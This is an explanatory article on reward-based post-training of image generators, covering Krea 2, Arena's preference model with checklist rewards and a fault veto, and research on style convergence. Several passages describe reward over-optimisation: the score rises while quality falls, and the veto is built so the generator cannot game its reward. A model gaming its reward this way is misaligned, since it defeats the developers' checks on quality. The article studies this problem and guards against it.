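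Krea 2 has a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description before the image generator runs. When Krea trained the expander on the quality of the resulting pictures, the expander tended to settle on one safe style. The team added a reward for visual variety within each group of pictures and tried reducing it over time, but variety collapsed soon after the reward became too small. If someone types "a cat" and gets a glossy portrait, the style may therefore come from the expander as well as the generator.

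Lee and colleagues do not report how many annotators there were or what instructions they received, so outsiders can't compare Krea's taste with that of HPDv2's labelers or Pick-a-Pic's users. Baidu disclosed more, describing how annotators ranked pictures for its ERNIE-Image scorer.

### Training on Arena's votes

Arena, the company behind the public leaderboard, used the choices of as many people as possible, the opposite of Krea's approach. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on pairs of pictures from more than 100 generators. The team first removed careless voters and poor prompts.

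The team randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures by at most 5%. This may stop the scorer from relying on tiny differences in colour, but the changes are far too small to teach it that a dark or grainy picture can be good.

When the team tuned FLUX.2-dev on this score alone, the score kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. They therefore added two checklists, which a vision-language model answers for every picture:

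- The first covers requested content, with about 18 questions per prompt. If the picture has no cat, a question about the cat's colour also counts as failed.
- The second covers unwanted additions. It applies only when the prompt is strict, as in "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". A prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, so the program skips this check.

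A language model sorted the prompts, and on 400 of them it agreed with people 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

The team then inspected 205 failures of the tuned generator and found two recurring kinds. It added garbled text that nobody had asked for, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator. They built a detector for each fault and used it as a veto on the preference score:

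$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the preference score relative to the batch average, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 if not. A faulty picture with a score of 1.2 drops to 0, and one with −0.5 stays at −0.5. A picture without faults gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detectors' checks. The win rate was 63% with this veto and 53% when the team used a bonus for passing instead.

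The table shows how often two judge models preferred the tuned FLUX.2-dev to the untuned one on 1,000 prompts.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference score and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with the check on additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with the veto as well | 63.5% | 56.7% |
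| Average of the weights of the last two versions | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Combining the preference score with the content checklist made the largest difference. These figures can vary by about 3 points by chance, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, so the smaller gains measured with GPT-5.4 as judge are a more independent estimate. Training a second generator, Ideogram 4, without the checklists made its images worse, and Gemini preferred them to the untuned model's only 27% of the time.

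Training the preference model on more comparisons helped, but with diminishing returns. A model trained on 10,000 comparisons led to a win rate of 54%, one trained on 100,000 to 61%, and one trained on the full dataset to 64%. A developer with 100,000 good comparisons could apparently get most of the benefit.

On Arena itself, the tuned FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202 points, up from 1,133 for the untuned version, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons between the two. The tuned Ideogram 4 scored 1,224, up from 1,204, and became the highest-rated open model, though the gain could be much smaller given the margins of error.

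These human votes confirm that the recipe works for Arena's voters. They are weaker evidence about anyone else, because the preference model learned from earlier votes on the same site, and Ban and colleagues work for the company that runs it. The recipe also has no safeguard against a preference for attractive faces, which Mannering and colleagues found in rankings by other people. Ban's team tested two generators with one training run for each setting, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

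### Have released models converged in style?

Lee and colleagues write that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics. They give this as the reason for building Krea 2 but report no measurements of the convergence.

*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that each of four open generators has recognizable visual traits. In one test, vision-language models described the style of the images, and a simple classifier learned which words were associated with which generator. "Warm", "dreamy" and "gentle" suggested Hunyuan-Image, while "dark" suggested Qwen-Image.

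So these models have not become identical, but they could have become more alike and still be easy to tell apart.

*Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) tested whether image generators reduce the differences between prompts. Three language models described the same kinds of pictures, each in a recognizable style, and image generators made pictures from the descriptions. A classifier shown pictures from FLUX.1-schnell identified which language model had written the description 49.85% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Some differences between the descriptions therefore carried over into the pictures, but many did not.

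This could be a sign of a strong house style. But language models also differ in sentence length and choice of synonyms, and a generator that drew "big" and "large" identically would be working correctly. The test also used only generators from 2024 or earlier.

Testing directly for convergence requires comparing generators over time. Researchers could give the same prompts to the leading generators of each year since 2022 and measure the average visual distance between different models' pictures within each year. If the distance shrinks from year to year, the models are converging. Adding photographs and illustrations by people to the comparison would help show whether the models are approaching a narrow style or getting better at depicting the same world.

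### Tuning, data and size change together

Even a clear measurement of convergence wouldn't show what caused it. Generators share training data, network designs and text encoders as well as scorers, and many are trained on images made by other generators. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* similarly reports that it can't trace the differences between generators to data, architecture or any other single component.

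Cloudflare's product page, *Krea 2 Large*, describes Krea's large model as having "softer post-training" than the medium one and producing rawer, more textured pictures. Heavier tuning may explain the medium model's more polished look, but the large model is also more than twice the size, and a bigger network may draw texture better.

Developers also choose what to publish. Krea sells an alternative to the AI look, so it benefits if readers think other models' images all look the same. Its admissions about its own work are more credible because they don't help sell the product. They include oversaturated early versions, malformed limbs and a prompt expander that fell into one style.

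Krea's release of two versions of Krea 2 allows a better experiment. Krea describes Raw as the pretrained base model, and Turbo is the finished one. Researchers could give both the same prompts and measure saturation, blur and variety. Because the pretraining data is the same, any differences would show the combined effect of the later stages. Those stages presumably include distillation, which trains a model to work in fewer steps and can itself alter the pictures. To isolate the effect of the aesthetic reward, Krea would have to release the versions saved just before and just after reinforcement learning, or repeat that stage without the reward.
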